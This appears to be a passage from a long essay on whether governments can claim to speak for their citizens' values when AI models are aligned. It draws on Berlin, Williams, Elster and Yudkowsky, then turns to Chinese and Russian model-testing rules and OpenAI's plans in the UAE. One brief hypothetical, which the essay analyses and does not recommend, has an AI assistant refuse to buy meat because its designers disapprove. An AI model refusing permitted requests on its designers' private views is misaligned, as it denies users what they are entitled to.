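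Berlin accepts that the first step is sometimes right. He objects to the third, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what a person would choose if he were different as what he chooses now. A ruler who stops at the second step still admits that he is overriding people and has to justify it, while one who takes the third can claim that he has nothing to justify because he is doing what they chose.

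Berlin observes that rulers have also identified people's hidden, true selves with a class, a nation, a church or a state. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he described the belief that it hardly matters how much people are controlled if the control comes from "my representatives, or my nation". He thought the Soviet Union seemed to hold this view.

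The vanguard party is a clear political example of a claim to know what people would want on reflection. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Vladimir Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would get only as far as trade-union demands, such as higher wages, and that a party of professional revolutionaries had to bring them socialist ideas from outside. The party was supposed to understand interests that workers would recognize as their own once they understood their position. In the election to Russia's Constituent Assembly in November 1917, Lenin's Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote. Lenin argued that most people had voted before they could know the full significance of the October Revolution. His government closed the assembly in January 1918, after a single sitting.

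Lenin's complaint had some basis. The largest party, the Socialist Revolutionaries, had split after drawing up its list of candidates, so voters could not choose between its two wings. But the obvious remedy was a new election once people knew more, and the Bolsheviks never held a competitive one. The ruling parties of China and Vietnam still describe themselves as vanguards in their constitutions.

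Berlin also explains why citizens find such a claim hard to contest. A ruler who is sure that his law is rational assumes that every rational person will approve of it, so he takes disapproval as a sign of irrationality. Because he treats both support and opposition as confirming his view of the people, an outsider can learn nothing about them from that view. To make a claim worth testing, a government would have to say what citizens would conclude if they knew more, and then let people other than its officials inform them.

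Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the third step, because his AI would predict what Fred would want without treating it as something Fred had already asked for. Yudkowsky also wants to discount long-range predictions more steeply when they recommend an action than when they warn against one. He would accept a distant prediction of regret as a reason to stop something, but would require much more certainty and agreement before steering humankind toward one particular future. A vanguard party reverses these priorities, because it remakes a whole society based on a long-range prediction.

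### Agreement that the government produced

Some of the rulers Berlin criticizes predict that their citizens will later agree with them. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that the state could compel uneducated people because they would later recognize its reasons. If they do later agree, the state may have produced that agreement, even though it seems to vindicate the state.

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, takes it as an axiom that power does not justify itself. A government that claims authority over people, and doesn't merely fight them, therefore owes each of them a justification. Their acceptance of that justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it. Williams calls this the critical theory principle. He considers it sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced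 by" coercive power.

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) discusses state-owned media and compulsory schools as examples. Both can shape beliefs without anyone threatening the believer, although compulsory schooling depends on the state's threat to force parents to send their children. Aytac quotes Williams, who writes in an earlier book that people who learn they accept a moral claim only because of somebody's power have no reason to go on accepting it. This suggests asking whether a person would keep a belief after learning how she came to hold it and hearing the rival accounts.

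In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster describes how people's wishes can shrink to fit what is available without anyone manipulating them, and without their noticing or choosing the change. He calls these wishes adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Stoics who train themselves not to want wealth are different because they change their wishes deliberately. Learning is also different. Elster imagines a man who prefers the country while he lives there and the city after he moves to it. If moving back would make him prefer the country again, his wishes are just following his circumstances. If he has tried both and still prefers the city wherever he lives, he has probably learned something.

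Elster doubted that rulers can usually produce resignation on purpose. Rulers benefit when people stop wanting what they cannot have, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Berlin imagined a tyrant who deliberately conditions his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only being able to do what one wishes, this tyrant would have freed them.

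Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper on which values AI developers should aim for, describe attitudes that may be adaptations to bad institutions. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common or extremely widespread. These people were describing what they see, and some of them may detest it. On a question closer to values, fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that an official is never justified in taking a bribe. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational responses to institutions that serve a small elite, and argue that an AI trained on them would help preserve those institutions.

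Adapted values can also outlast their cause. Kazeev and Phan cite research finding that the descendants of African populations heavily exposed to the slave trades are still less trusting than others. This makes Elster's test harder to use on a whole society, because values that began as adaptations may not change back within a lifetime.

A woman in a country whose government runs the schools and the news might say that competing parties would bring chaos. She may have learned this in a compulsory politics class or from state television. She may have followed the war in Iraq after 2003, or talked to a cousin who lived through it. Or she may have lost interest in elections because she has never voted in one that mattered. Williams's principle is a reason to discount what she learned from the class or television, and Elster's account is a reason to discount her indifference, but neither is a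 reason to dismiss what her cousin told her. In practice these influences mix, since the state also chose which pictures of Iraq she saw.

Democratic governments also run compulsory schools, which teach children to value democracy. If any influence from the state disqualified a belief, the Danes' approval of their constitution would count for little. But a Danish pupil who doubts what the teacher says can find newspapers and politicians who disagree, and can safely repeat their arguments. Denmark differs in degree from a state that imprisons its critics, but the difference is large enough to matter.

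Discounting people's acceptance of a government leaves an observer with less evidence about what they would want on reflection. It does not show that they would reject the government. Exiled opponents who assume that their compatriots would agree with them if not for propaganda are, like the vanguard party, claiming to know what other people would want on reflection.

Aytac objects that the principle excludes too much. People can accept a state's power without being coerced into it, for example because they identify with a state that exercises power over others. Some Russians warmed to their government out of pride after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and it had not coerced them into that pride. Aytac concludes that a theory about domination should not disqualify this kind of acceptance. That may be right for deciding whether a state is legitimate. But what those Russians would want on reflection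 depends more on whether their pride would survive a long conversation with people who fled Crimea.

### An AI that needs no spokesman

If citizens' public statements are poor evidence of their values, a government might say that someone has to interpret them. The strongest reply draws on the kind of AI that Yudkowsky imagined, which could model each citizen's mind and work out what that person would want with more knowledge and time. People need spokesmen because nobody can question a billion people at length, or find out what each would think after years of study. Such an AI would not need the government's account, even if that account were accurate. Preference falsification would not mislead it, because it would not depend on what citizens dare to say in public. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay about whom to include, lists a separate process for each human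 being among the possible designs.

Arbital's political case for including everyone also supports drawing on each person's wishes directly. Before anyone knows the results, no one has much basis for asking others to accept his extrapolated wishes in place of a neighbor's. A government that wanted to stand in for its citizens would have to show that its reflections were a better guide to their wishes than their own.

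This is a good argument against a government that says its people need it to interpret their values. But people would still have to build the AI, and their choices would affect its answers, starting with the choice of data. Developers who cannot read brains have to rely on what people write, say and do. In a state that watches its citizens, a frightened critic and a sincere supporter may leave nearly identical records. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the AI more confident without helping it tell the critic from the supporter.

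Developers would also have to choose the first method an AI uses to work out what people want, since Yudkowsky argues that it cannot start without one. He hopes the AI could then use that method to find out which method people would prefer and switch to it, so that the programmers need not get everything right. This would correct some mistakes, but the AI would still be using the first method to interpret people's wishes about its replacement, so a serious bias in that method could survive every revision.

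The starting date also matters. LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition ties what is right for a person to that person's mind at a particular moment. If that person later took a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because the standard comes from his mind before the pill. This protects people's values from later tampering, but a state that has already shaped its citizens has in effect given them the pill before the AI starts. Learning how their beliefs arose might undo some of the effect, depending on how the designers define better knowledge and sound argument.

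The LessWrong article acknowledges part of this problem. Some things change people's minds without being good reasons, and its extreme example is spinning patterns that hack the brain. The AI therefore needs conditions that separate valid arguments from mere influence, and these are supposed to come from the person's own standards. But a government can teach those standards, so someone who learned at school that foreign criticism is hostile propaganda may sincerely exclude it from the valid arguments. Arbital concedes that even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. The table shows how two designers could specify the same conditions differently.

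| Idealizing condition | What a designer must decide | A one-party state's designer might | A liberal designer might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Which sources count as knowledge | Treat the official history as fact | Include banned and foreign histories |
| Hearing more arguments | What separates argument from manipulation | Exclude foreign criticism as subversion | Admit nearly everything that people say in open debate |
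| Understanding oneself and having more self-control | Which part of a person should govern the rest | Regard the wish for political freedom as selfishness | Regard obedience as a habit to question |
| Growing up further together | With whom people grow up | Include only fellow citizens | Include people from everywhere |

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* also describes a safeguard that Yudkowsky suggested, a "last judge" who could stop the result if it had gone horribly wrong. If a state built the system, it would presumably appoint the judge. Even if the AI worked out separately what each citizen would want on reflection, it could then still give the government's answer. That answer would be harder to dispute than a minister's because it would seem to come from the citizens.

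### Whether the conditions favor liberal values

The right-hand column of the table is not neutral either. A defender of Confucian or Islamic government could say that people learn what is worth wanting by practicing a way of life under good teachers, and that constant questioning destroys commitments that would have served them well. An AI that exposed everyone to every argument might record a loss of faith as an improvement in understanding.

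Two observations by Berlin, himself a liberal, support this objection. He agreed with James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of John Stuart Mill, that integrity and love of truth grow at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland and New England, as in tolerant ones. He also noticed that people sometimes prefer rough treatment by rulers of their own nation or class, who recognize them as equals, to considerate government by outsiders. A designer who assumed that all of them would drop this preference on reflection would ignore their actual wishes in favor of their "real" ones. Williams wondered whether an American philosopher's conviction that hate speech is a basic right came partly from "a culturally injected overdose of the First Amendment".

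How much the objection helps a government depends on what the government claims. A vanguard party says that people would agree with it if they understood more. That makes understanding the standard, so the party cannot consistently object when outsiders ask what its citizens think after reading banned books. A monarchy that claims to guard a revealed religion can object more consistently, because it need not say that more information leads people to the truth. But then it cannot expect outsiders to take its word that its people would endorse its rule after reflection.

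Defenders of extrapolation deny that they are building in liberalism. Arbital rejects the idea that an AI should simply optimize liberal democratic values. Writing those values into a superintelligence would lock in today's definition of them, and calling every change toward them progress assumes that we already know where progress leads. Arbital compares extrapolation to the experimental method, which lets two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron agree on how to measure it. The comparison works for people who accept the method, but the religious objector disputes the method itself.

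Yudkowsky answers more directly that the AI should extrapolate people's values in the way those people would wish. If someone does not want certain desires to count, the AI takes that into account, and if people would not want a machine to predict them at all, the attempt should fail harmlessly. He also says that if a sacred text really is the source of all goodness, its followers lose nothing, since informed people would come to accept it. This should reassure believers who think informed people would accept their faith, but it offers less to those who think faith has to come before understanding.

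Williams defends liberalism without claiming that its picture of the person is correct. He argues that a state owes its subjects a justification that makes sense to them, and that most successful justifications in history were not liberal. Under modern conditions, he thinks, people see through the older stories about divine right or natural hierarchy, so only a liberal justification will do "now and around here". He accepts that some present-day non-liberal states may be legitimate to some extent, and asks who in the country accepts the official justification and whether it could survive criticism and outside information without more coercion. Critics say that his theory relies on moral claims it was supposed to do without. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) rejects this charge.

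The objection is weakest against giving people accurate factual information and strongest against conditions that favor private questioning over trust in a teacher or tradition. Few traditions teach that people judge better when they hold false beliefs about, for example, how many people died in a famine. A careful designer could run the extrapolation under several sets of conditions, including ones that a religious traditionalist would accept. Values that came out the same each time could reasonably be attributed to the citizens. Where the results differed, the answer would depend on the conditions, and the designer would not be justified in claiming to know what the citizens really want.

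### Expert and democratic justifications of an AI's values

Someone still has to choose the conditions, and that person needs a justification for choosing. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the expert approach, which the paper calls epistocratic, developers take an AI's values from moral theories or from people with recognized expertise. In the democratic approach, the people affected decide. If experts could prove which values were correct, that would be enough justification, but no such proof is available because reasonable people disagree about values and about whether correct answers exist. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to supply the missing justification politically, by giving everyone affected a say.

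A vanguard party justifies speaking for its citizens by claiming expertise. But if moral philosophers cannot establish which values are correct, a propaganda department cannot either, and an unelected government cannot appeal to a vote instead.

One argument for asking the people, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, is that large groups can be more accurate than any of their members. Suppose *n* people vote independently on a question with two answers, one of which is right, and each has a probability *p* of choosing the right one. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as *n* grows. When *p* is 0.55, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent of the time. When *p* is 0.45, these figures fall to about 16 percent and less than 0.1 percent, so the larger group is more likely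 to be wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom meet the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that experts could also hold a vote, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is itself in doubt. Censorship adds another problem. If everyone hears the same false report, their votes are no longer independent, and each voter's chance of being right may fall below one half on the questions the government cares about most. This is a reason to distrust majority opinion formed under censorship, but it doesn't make the censor who caused the error more credible than the majority.

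The other main argument concerns coercion. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of it. To conclude from such cases that an AI's values need democratic approval, one would have to show four things:

- Designers can coerce users through an AI's values.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
- Experts could not justify or prevent it by other means.

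Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with arguments for aligning AI democratically. Users are not coerced if they can easily switch to another assistant, or do for themselves what an assistant refuses to do, such as buying meat. Keeping several differently aligned AIs available might therefore solve the problem of coercion without a vote. A democratic procedure also rests on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected may reject, and a vote cannot justify its own rules or settle who is entitled to vote. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, and adding safeguards against AI monopolies.

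Their point about switching between models matters most in non-democratic states. When a government licenses chatbots and blocks foreign ones, its citizens can't switch to the alternatives that would have made a restrictive model harmless. They have a stronger claim to a say in the model's values than people who can choose among a dozen models, but they are less likely to be given that say.

Kazeev and Phan defend something closer to the expert approach. They argue that developers should train AI toward people's aspirations, not their revealed preferences, and they propose a floor that no local preference can override. The AI should aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it should adapt to local language and customs, and to reasonable differences such as how much weight to give the family over the individual. It should not help with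 bribery, even where bribery is normal. They reply to those who want democratic legitimacy that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair procedure does not guarantee good norms.

Proponents of minimum standards for AI, such as accuracy, honesty and predictable rules, acknowledge that the standards come from a particular tradition, which critics may call Western and post-Enlightenment. They argue that each standard can be judged by something other than popularity. One can compare a factual claim with reality and a medical recommendation with the patient's health, but no similar check exists for attitudes to gender roles. They also see these three standards as means to almost any goal, so people with very different values have reason to want them. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes would still have to be honest, even if it concluded that humanity on reflection would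 welcome some kindly deception.

Kazeev and Phan claim to know what people aspire to. Aspirations are idealized values, so Berlin's warning applies to this claim too. But they stay close to what people say. People say they want honest and accurate AI but reward flattering answers, and Kazeev and Phan go by what people say they want. Most users would probably agree with that choice if someone explained the problem to them. Their treatment of lawfulness is less secure. They define it as the predictable and uniform application of rules, but a state could predictably and uniformly punish every critic of its ruler. Kazeev and Phan say they are not endorsing every statute, but their definition alone does not exclude a statute that punishes such criticism.

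They rely on accuracy and honesty to limit what such a state can demand. If a law requires a model to leave something out, they would have the developer comply as narrowly as possible and tell users about each omission or, where it can't, at least publish the kinds of restriction that apply. A model can also decline to discuss a subject. But some governments require models to affirm particular claims, and a model cannot honestly affirm a false one. The developer then has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan report that developers have done both.

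## Claims made by governments, and how outsiders treat them

Governments that regulate what AI models may say seldom present the rules as officials' own preferences. Chinese regulators invoke values that the Communist Party says the nation shares, and Russian regulators invoke traditional values. Foreign companies and other states must decide whether to take a government's word about its people, often while they have business with that government.

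### China's account of its own democracy

China's leaders say that their country has a fuller kind of democracy than Western countries do. Xi Jinping spoke of "whole-process people's democracy" on a visit to Shanghai in 2019. In December 2021, a few days before the United States held a summit of democracies, China's State Council, the central government, set out the idea in a white paper called *China: Democracy That Works*. The State Council argued that a country is not a true democracy if its people are politically active only when they vote. It said that citizens should also take part in consultation, decision-making, management and oversight, and that democracy should solve the problems people want solved.

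Chinese citizens vote directly only for deputies to township and county congresses. Those deputies choose the deputies at the next level, and so on up to the National People's Congress, which chooses the president. In March 2023 it gave Xi Jinping a third term by 2,952 votes to none. Ten or more voters can nominate a candidate for a local congress, but officials control the final list, and police have harassed people who tried to run independently. Since the constitution makes the Party's leadership a defining feature of the system, no vote can remove the Party from power.

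A government's claim to speak for its citizens has more substance when it consults them. In September 2023 Chinese lawmakers published a draft law that would have punished people for clothing or speech that hurt the feelings of the Chinese nation. Roughly 100,000 people sent in comments, many of them asking who would decide what the nation felt, and the next draft left the phrase out. This is good evidence that Chinese officials sometimes listen. It also shows that they had misjudged how people would react to a law written in the name of national feeling, and that they learned this only because people could safely object to this particular clause.

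The State Council also wrote in its white paper that a country's own people, not a handful of outsiders, should judge whether it is democratic. Saward could agree, since he thinks a claim to represent people is legitimate only if they can safely reject it. But the Chinese people have no safe way to judge their system unfavorably. In October 2022, police took away a man who hung banners from a Beijing bridge calling for votes instead of a leader.

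### How Chinese regulators test a model's values

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or damages the country's image, along with content such as ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. It also requires providers to make their models' answers more accurate.

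The Chinese Communist Party announced twelve core socialist values at its 2012 congress, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendship. Most Chinese citizens and most Danes would probably endorse all twelve. The values are too broad for a developer to infer from them how a model should answer a worker who asks about independent trade unions, so officials have to decide what they mean.

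They supply much of it through the approval procedure. A company needs approval if it offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilize people. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 gives the pass marks, and the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The company samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
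2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.
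5. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the results and tests the model itself, and then the national office decides.

The fourth step stops a company from passing by making its model silent about politics, so on political questions a developer cannot use the disclosed omissions that Kazeev and Phan recommend. None of the steps involves asking citizens what they value.

The rules have since become more formal and extensive. A national standard along the same lines took effect in November 2025. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and in December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for AI companions that would require training data to be consistent with core socialist values. Companies have won some relief. The 2023 measures kept the draft's values clause but, unlike the draft, exempt models that a company does not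 offer to the public.

### Russia's law on traditional values

Russia's law is newer and reaches fewer developers. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, gave the bill all three readings on 7 and 8 July 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). President Vladimir Putin signed it, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, with developers' obligations following on 1 March 2027, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a report by the law firm sl.legal.

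The law lists "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" among its principles. A developer has to prove conformity only if it wants the state to class its model as "sovereign" or "national". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a Russian company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development, while a national model may include foreign components under open-source licenses. In both cases Russians must control the developer, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centers inside the country.

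Models classified as sovereign or national can receive state support. The government may also reserve certain uses for them, and any model supplied for those uses would then have to pass the values check. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect the government to begin with state information systems but warn that it could add other uses. The law does not ban foreign models, and systems already in use by March 2027 have until September 2032 to comply with any restriction on reserved uses if their data stays in Russia.

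The law leaves the government to decide how to check a model's values, and the plan has changed. In August 2026 the authorities and the industry agreed that independent laboratories would do the checking and that no single organization would have a monopoly, according to CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026), which relies on sources of the newspaper *Vedomosti*. By late November the digital ministry had drafted rules that name one body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and provide federal funding for its work. The exiled television channel Дождь (TV Rain) found the draft on a government portal. According to its *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), a developer would disclose its model's architecture and size and give the laboratory unlimited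 access. The laboratory would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

Whoever writes the reference answers will decide in practice what the values mean. The list comes from a presidential decree of November 2022, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809*, and includes life, dignity, human rights, patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Many Russians would accept most of these in the abstract but still disagree about whether patriotism allows criticism of the war in Ukraine. The draft rules provide for publishing the test questions at most once a year. Russians could then see what the state is testing for, which is more than Chinese citizens can see of China's question banks, but developers could also train their models to pass.

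Putin defended the policy at an AI conference in Moscow on 26 November. According to Коммерсантъ's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), he said that a model trained on other people's values would quietly suggest them to millions of Russians, and that this concerned the sovereignty of "our thinking". The worry is reasonable, since people in any country could object to a chatbot that nudges them toward the outlook of its foreign developers. But the objection applies equally to the Kremlin, because a chatbot trained to follow a presidential decree could also change what Russians value.

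Russian businesses objected to the bill mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that the first version would raise expenses, slow down new products, push development abroad and cut Russians off from advanced technology. That version would have required developers of sovereign and national models to train them only on Russian data and employ only Russian citizens, and companies replied that no existing Russian model qualified. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the government dropped those requirements, along with a stricter category of "trusted" models. The clause on traditional values had also drawn questions, but the government kept it. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law would entrench Sberbank and Yandex. She also raised an unusual objection, that a law written in citizens' name almost entirely lacked protections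 for their rights, such as a right to opt out of AI.

The companies' point about components is easy to understand. Novaya Gazeta Europe, another exiled outlet, tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat are built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) notes that Yandex acknowledges this in its own documentation. These models could still qualify as national, because Qwen is open-source. The Russian state may therefore certify the traditional values of models built on a Chinese company's work. Further training can change what such a model says about Russia, and later tests of whose values these models express give some evidence of how much. But the certificate would show only that the finished model gave acceptable answers to the institute's questions.

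### OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates

Chinese and Russian regulators can require domestic companies to accept their account of national values, but foreign companies have more choice. On 6 February 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which explains how it would adapt its models for other countries. It says that AI should speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". According to OpenAI, governments around the world keep asking for this. The company was already piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia.

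The statement sets limits on local versions. OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance anywhere, or let anyone use them to erode participation in civic life. In products it offers directly to consumers, localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The answer must also identify anything added.

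OpenAI's rule on omissions lets it obey a government's law without accepting the government's claims about its citizens' values. The user is told that a law prevented an answer, and OpenAI does not attribute the restriction to the user's culture. The promise to reflect norms and values is vaguer. OpenAI names governments and institutions as the parties it hears from, but describes no method for finding out what a country's citizens value or for settling the matter when they disagree with their government. The requirement that facts stay the same limits the risk, but much of what people want from a chatbot is advice, on marriage or on whether to obey a parent, where no fact decides the answer.

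The same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Details were still under discussion, so the report is evidence of what the Emirati side wanted, not of what OpenAI agreed to build.

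Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, which has no political parties. Its Federal National Council only advises, and the rulers appoint half its members and choose who may vote for the others. Citizens are only about a tenth of the country's residents, so even a perfect account of Emirati values would leave out most of the people who use AI there.

A government may reasonably want a chatbot for its own staff to follow official policy, as a company would. OpenAI would be making a claim about Emirati values if it offered such a tool to the public as the Emirati version of ChatGPT, but not if it described the tool as the government's assistant. Albergotti reported that OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, which leaves residents an alternative, and would notify users when local law restricted an answer. However, OpenAI's promises about facts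 and notices cover products that it provides directly to consumers, and might not apply to a version that G42 ran for the government.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to be accommodating. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking a further $50 billion in early 2026. When a government is also an investor, its account of its subjects' values needs to be checked by someone who isn't seeking its money.

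### Who sits for a country at the United Nations

Diplomats have dealt with unelected governments for centuries, and their practice looks like a precedent for accepting such governments' word. Under the traditional rule of effective control, a government that controls a country's territory and population, and seems likely to keep control, can act for the state however it came to power. William Howard Taft, then the US chief justice, applied the rule in a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two years. Taft held that Tinoco could bind the country even though his government had broken the constitution and many states had refused to recognize it.

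Taft's ruling let outsiders rely on a ruler's authority over public business, but not in a transaction they knew served the ruler alone. A Canadian bank had paid out money to Tinoco as he prepared to flee, and it wanted Costa Rica to repay the sum. Taft refused because the bank knew that Tinoco meant to use the money to support himself abroad.

The United Nations usually seats whichever government controls a country. Egypt and Thailand kept their seats after their armies took power in 2013 and 2014. When two authorities claim the same seat, a 1950 resolution calls for the General Assembly to consider the purposes of the UN Charter and the circumstances of the case. A Credentials Committee of nine states reviews the claims, and the authority in control of the country has often failed to get the seat.

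| Country and period | Who controlled most of the country | Who held the UN seat |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1949–1971 | The Communist government in Beijing | The Nationalist government on Taiwan |
| Cambodia, 1979–1990 | A government installed by Vietnam | The ousted Khmer Rouge, later in a coalition |
| Haiti, 1991–1994 | The army | The ousted elected president's delegation |
| Afghanistan, 1996–2001 | The Taliban | The ousted government's delegation |
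| Afghanistan, after August 2021 | The Taliban | Diplomats of the fallen republic |
| Myanmar, after February 2021 | The army, with resistance in much of the country | The ousted elected government's ambassador |

The last two cases began in 2021. Kyaw Moe Tun, Myanmar's ambassador, denounced the army's coup before the General Assembly that February, and the army tried to replace him. The Taliban nominated their own ambassador in September. The committee postponed both decisions that December and again in each of the next three years, which left the existing delegations in place. Russia, by contrast, recognized the Taliban government in July 2025, the first state to do so.

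Myanmar had two sets of representatives within the UN system. In February 2022 the army's representatives appeared for the country at the International Court of Justice, where The Gambia had accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya. Kyaw Moe Tun, meanwhile, kept the country's seat in New York. This fits Rehfeld's view that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts, but an audience's choice of representative does not change what the people of Myanmar value.

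Cambodia is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a UN seat reflects a people's wishes. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians, yet they kept the country's seat because China, the United States and their partners opposed the Vietnamese occupation. The General Assembly came closest to judging whether a government represents its people in 1974, when it excluded the delegation of South Africa, whose government denied the Black majority a vote. It has not applied that reasoning to other states whose citizens lack a free vote, and doing so consistently would exclude many of its members.

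Diplomatic practice is a poor precedent for AI developers because states accept whoever controls a country or suits their alliances. The dispute over who represents Afghanistan at the UN, for example, doesn't help a company learn what Afghans think about girls' schooling, because neither the Taliban nor an envoy of the fallen republic has asked them in a free vote.

### Selling oil and describing values

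Recognition can also harm the people whose government receives it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge made this argument about natural resources in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). If an armed group overpowers a warehouse's guards and sells the goods, the buyers do not legally own them, but if it overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, the buyers do. Pogge called this power to sell a country's resources the international resource privilege. Rulers use the revenue to buy the weapons that keep them in power, and the prospect of that revenue gives others a reason to attempt a coup. A similar privilege lets rulers borrow in the country's name and leave the debt to their successors.

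Leif Wenar, another philosopher, developed the point in a 2008 article and in his book *Blood Oil* (2016). Most states have accepted, in the two main human rights covenants of 1966, that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. He argues that if the oil belongs to the people, a ruler who sells it needs their authorization. Citizens cannot have given it if they cannot learn about the sales, or if they could be killed or imprisoned for protesting against them. One of Wenar's examples is Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang has ruled since a coup in 1979 and his family has grown rich while much of the population stayed poor. Wenar concludes that companies that buy from such a ruler are receiving stolen goods, and that importing countries should change their own laws to stop these purchases.

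Some of this carries over to values. A ministry can write any account of what its people value, but the account gains much of its force when a developer builds it into a product and calls the result the country's values. This gives the ministry a power over its citizens that it would otherwise lack, much as the buyer's payment does for Obiang. Wenar's conditions also apply well here. Citizens cannot have authorized an account of their values if they have never seen it or could go to prison for disputing it.

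The comparison with oil sales fails because citizens lose ownership of the oil that Obiang sells, whereas Russians keep their values however badly a decree describes them. A false account of what people believe is more like forging their signature than stealing from them, and an accurate account takes nothing from anyone. The incentive to seize power is also weaker, since hardly anyone would stage a coup in order to tell an AI company what a country's citizens value.

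Outsiders have less excuse for relying on a ruler's account of citizens' values than for buying the ruler's oil. Anyone who wants the oil has to deal with whoever controls the wells, but an AI developer can learn about values from citizens, emigrants, novelists or a careful pollster. No law binds a foreign company to a government's description of its people, whereas property law protects the buyer of Obiang's oil.

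Wenar's critics reply that a boycott may hurt the poor before it hurts the ruler. Refusing to offer AI in a country could do similar harm, because people there would lose a tutor or a source of medical advice in their own language. A developer need not refuse, since it can serve Emiratis in Arabic without assuming they share the monarchy's politics.

### Principles that citizens help write

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens help write a national model's principles, using Denmark as its example. It builds on constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. The constitution would trace each statement to its source and make clear who wrote it and for whom. Citizens would contribute, a deliberative body would draft the text, and both would revise it at regular intervals.

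The body would give each provision one of these labels:

- **Settled:** deliberation has converged and nobody has a material objection. Commitments based on human rights count as settled from the start.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after informed discussion. The constitution prints the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing and a note of who proposed it and why.
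- **Underdetermined:** the text deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance where the laws of different countries conflict.

Anyone taking part may propose that a provision is contested, but must show that a group, not just a few individuals, disagrees with it, and that the disagreement is about values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The same body writes both versions, because a separate author might draft the minority's badly. Beltoft and colleagues point out that a record of losing positions lets people check whether one group loses every time. Chinese and Russian regulators want a single acceptable answer, so their procedures leave no such record.

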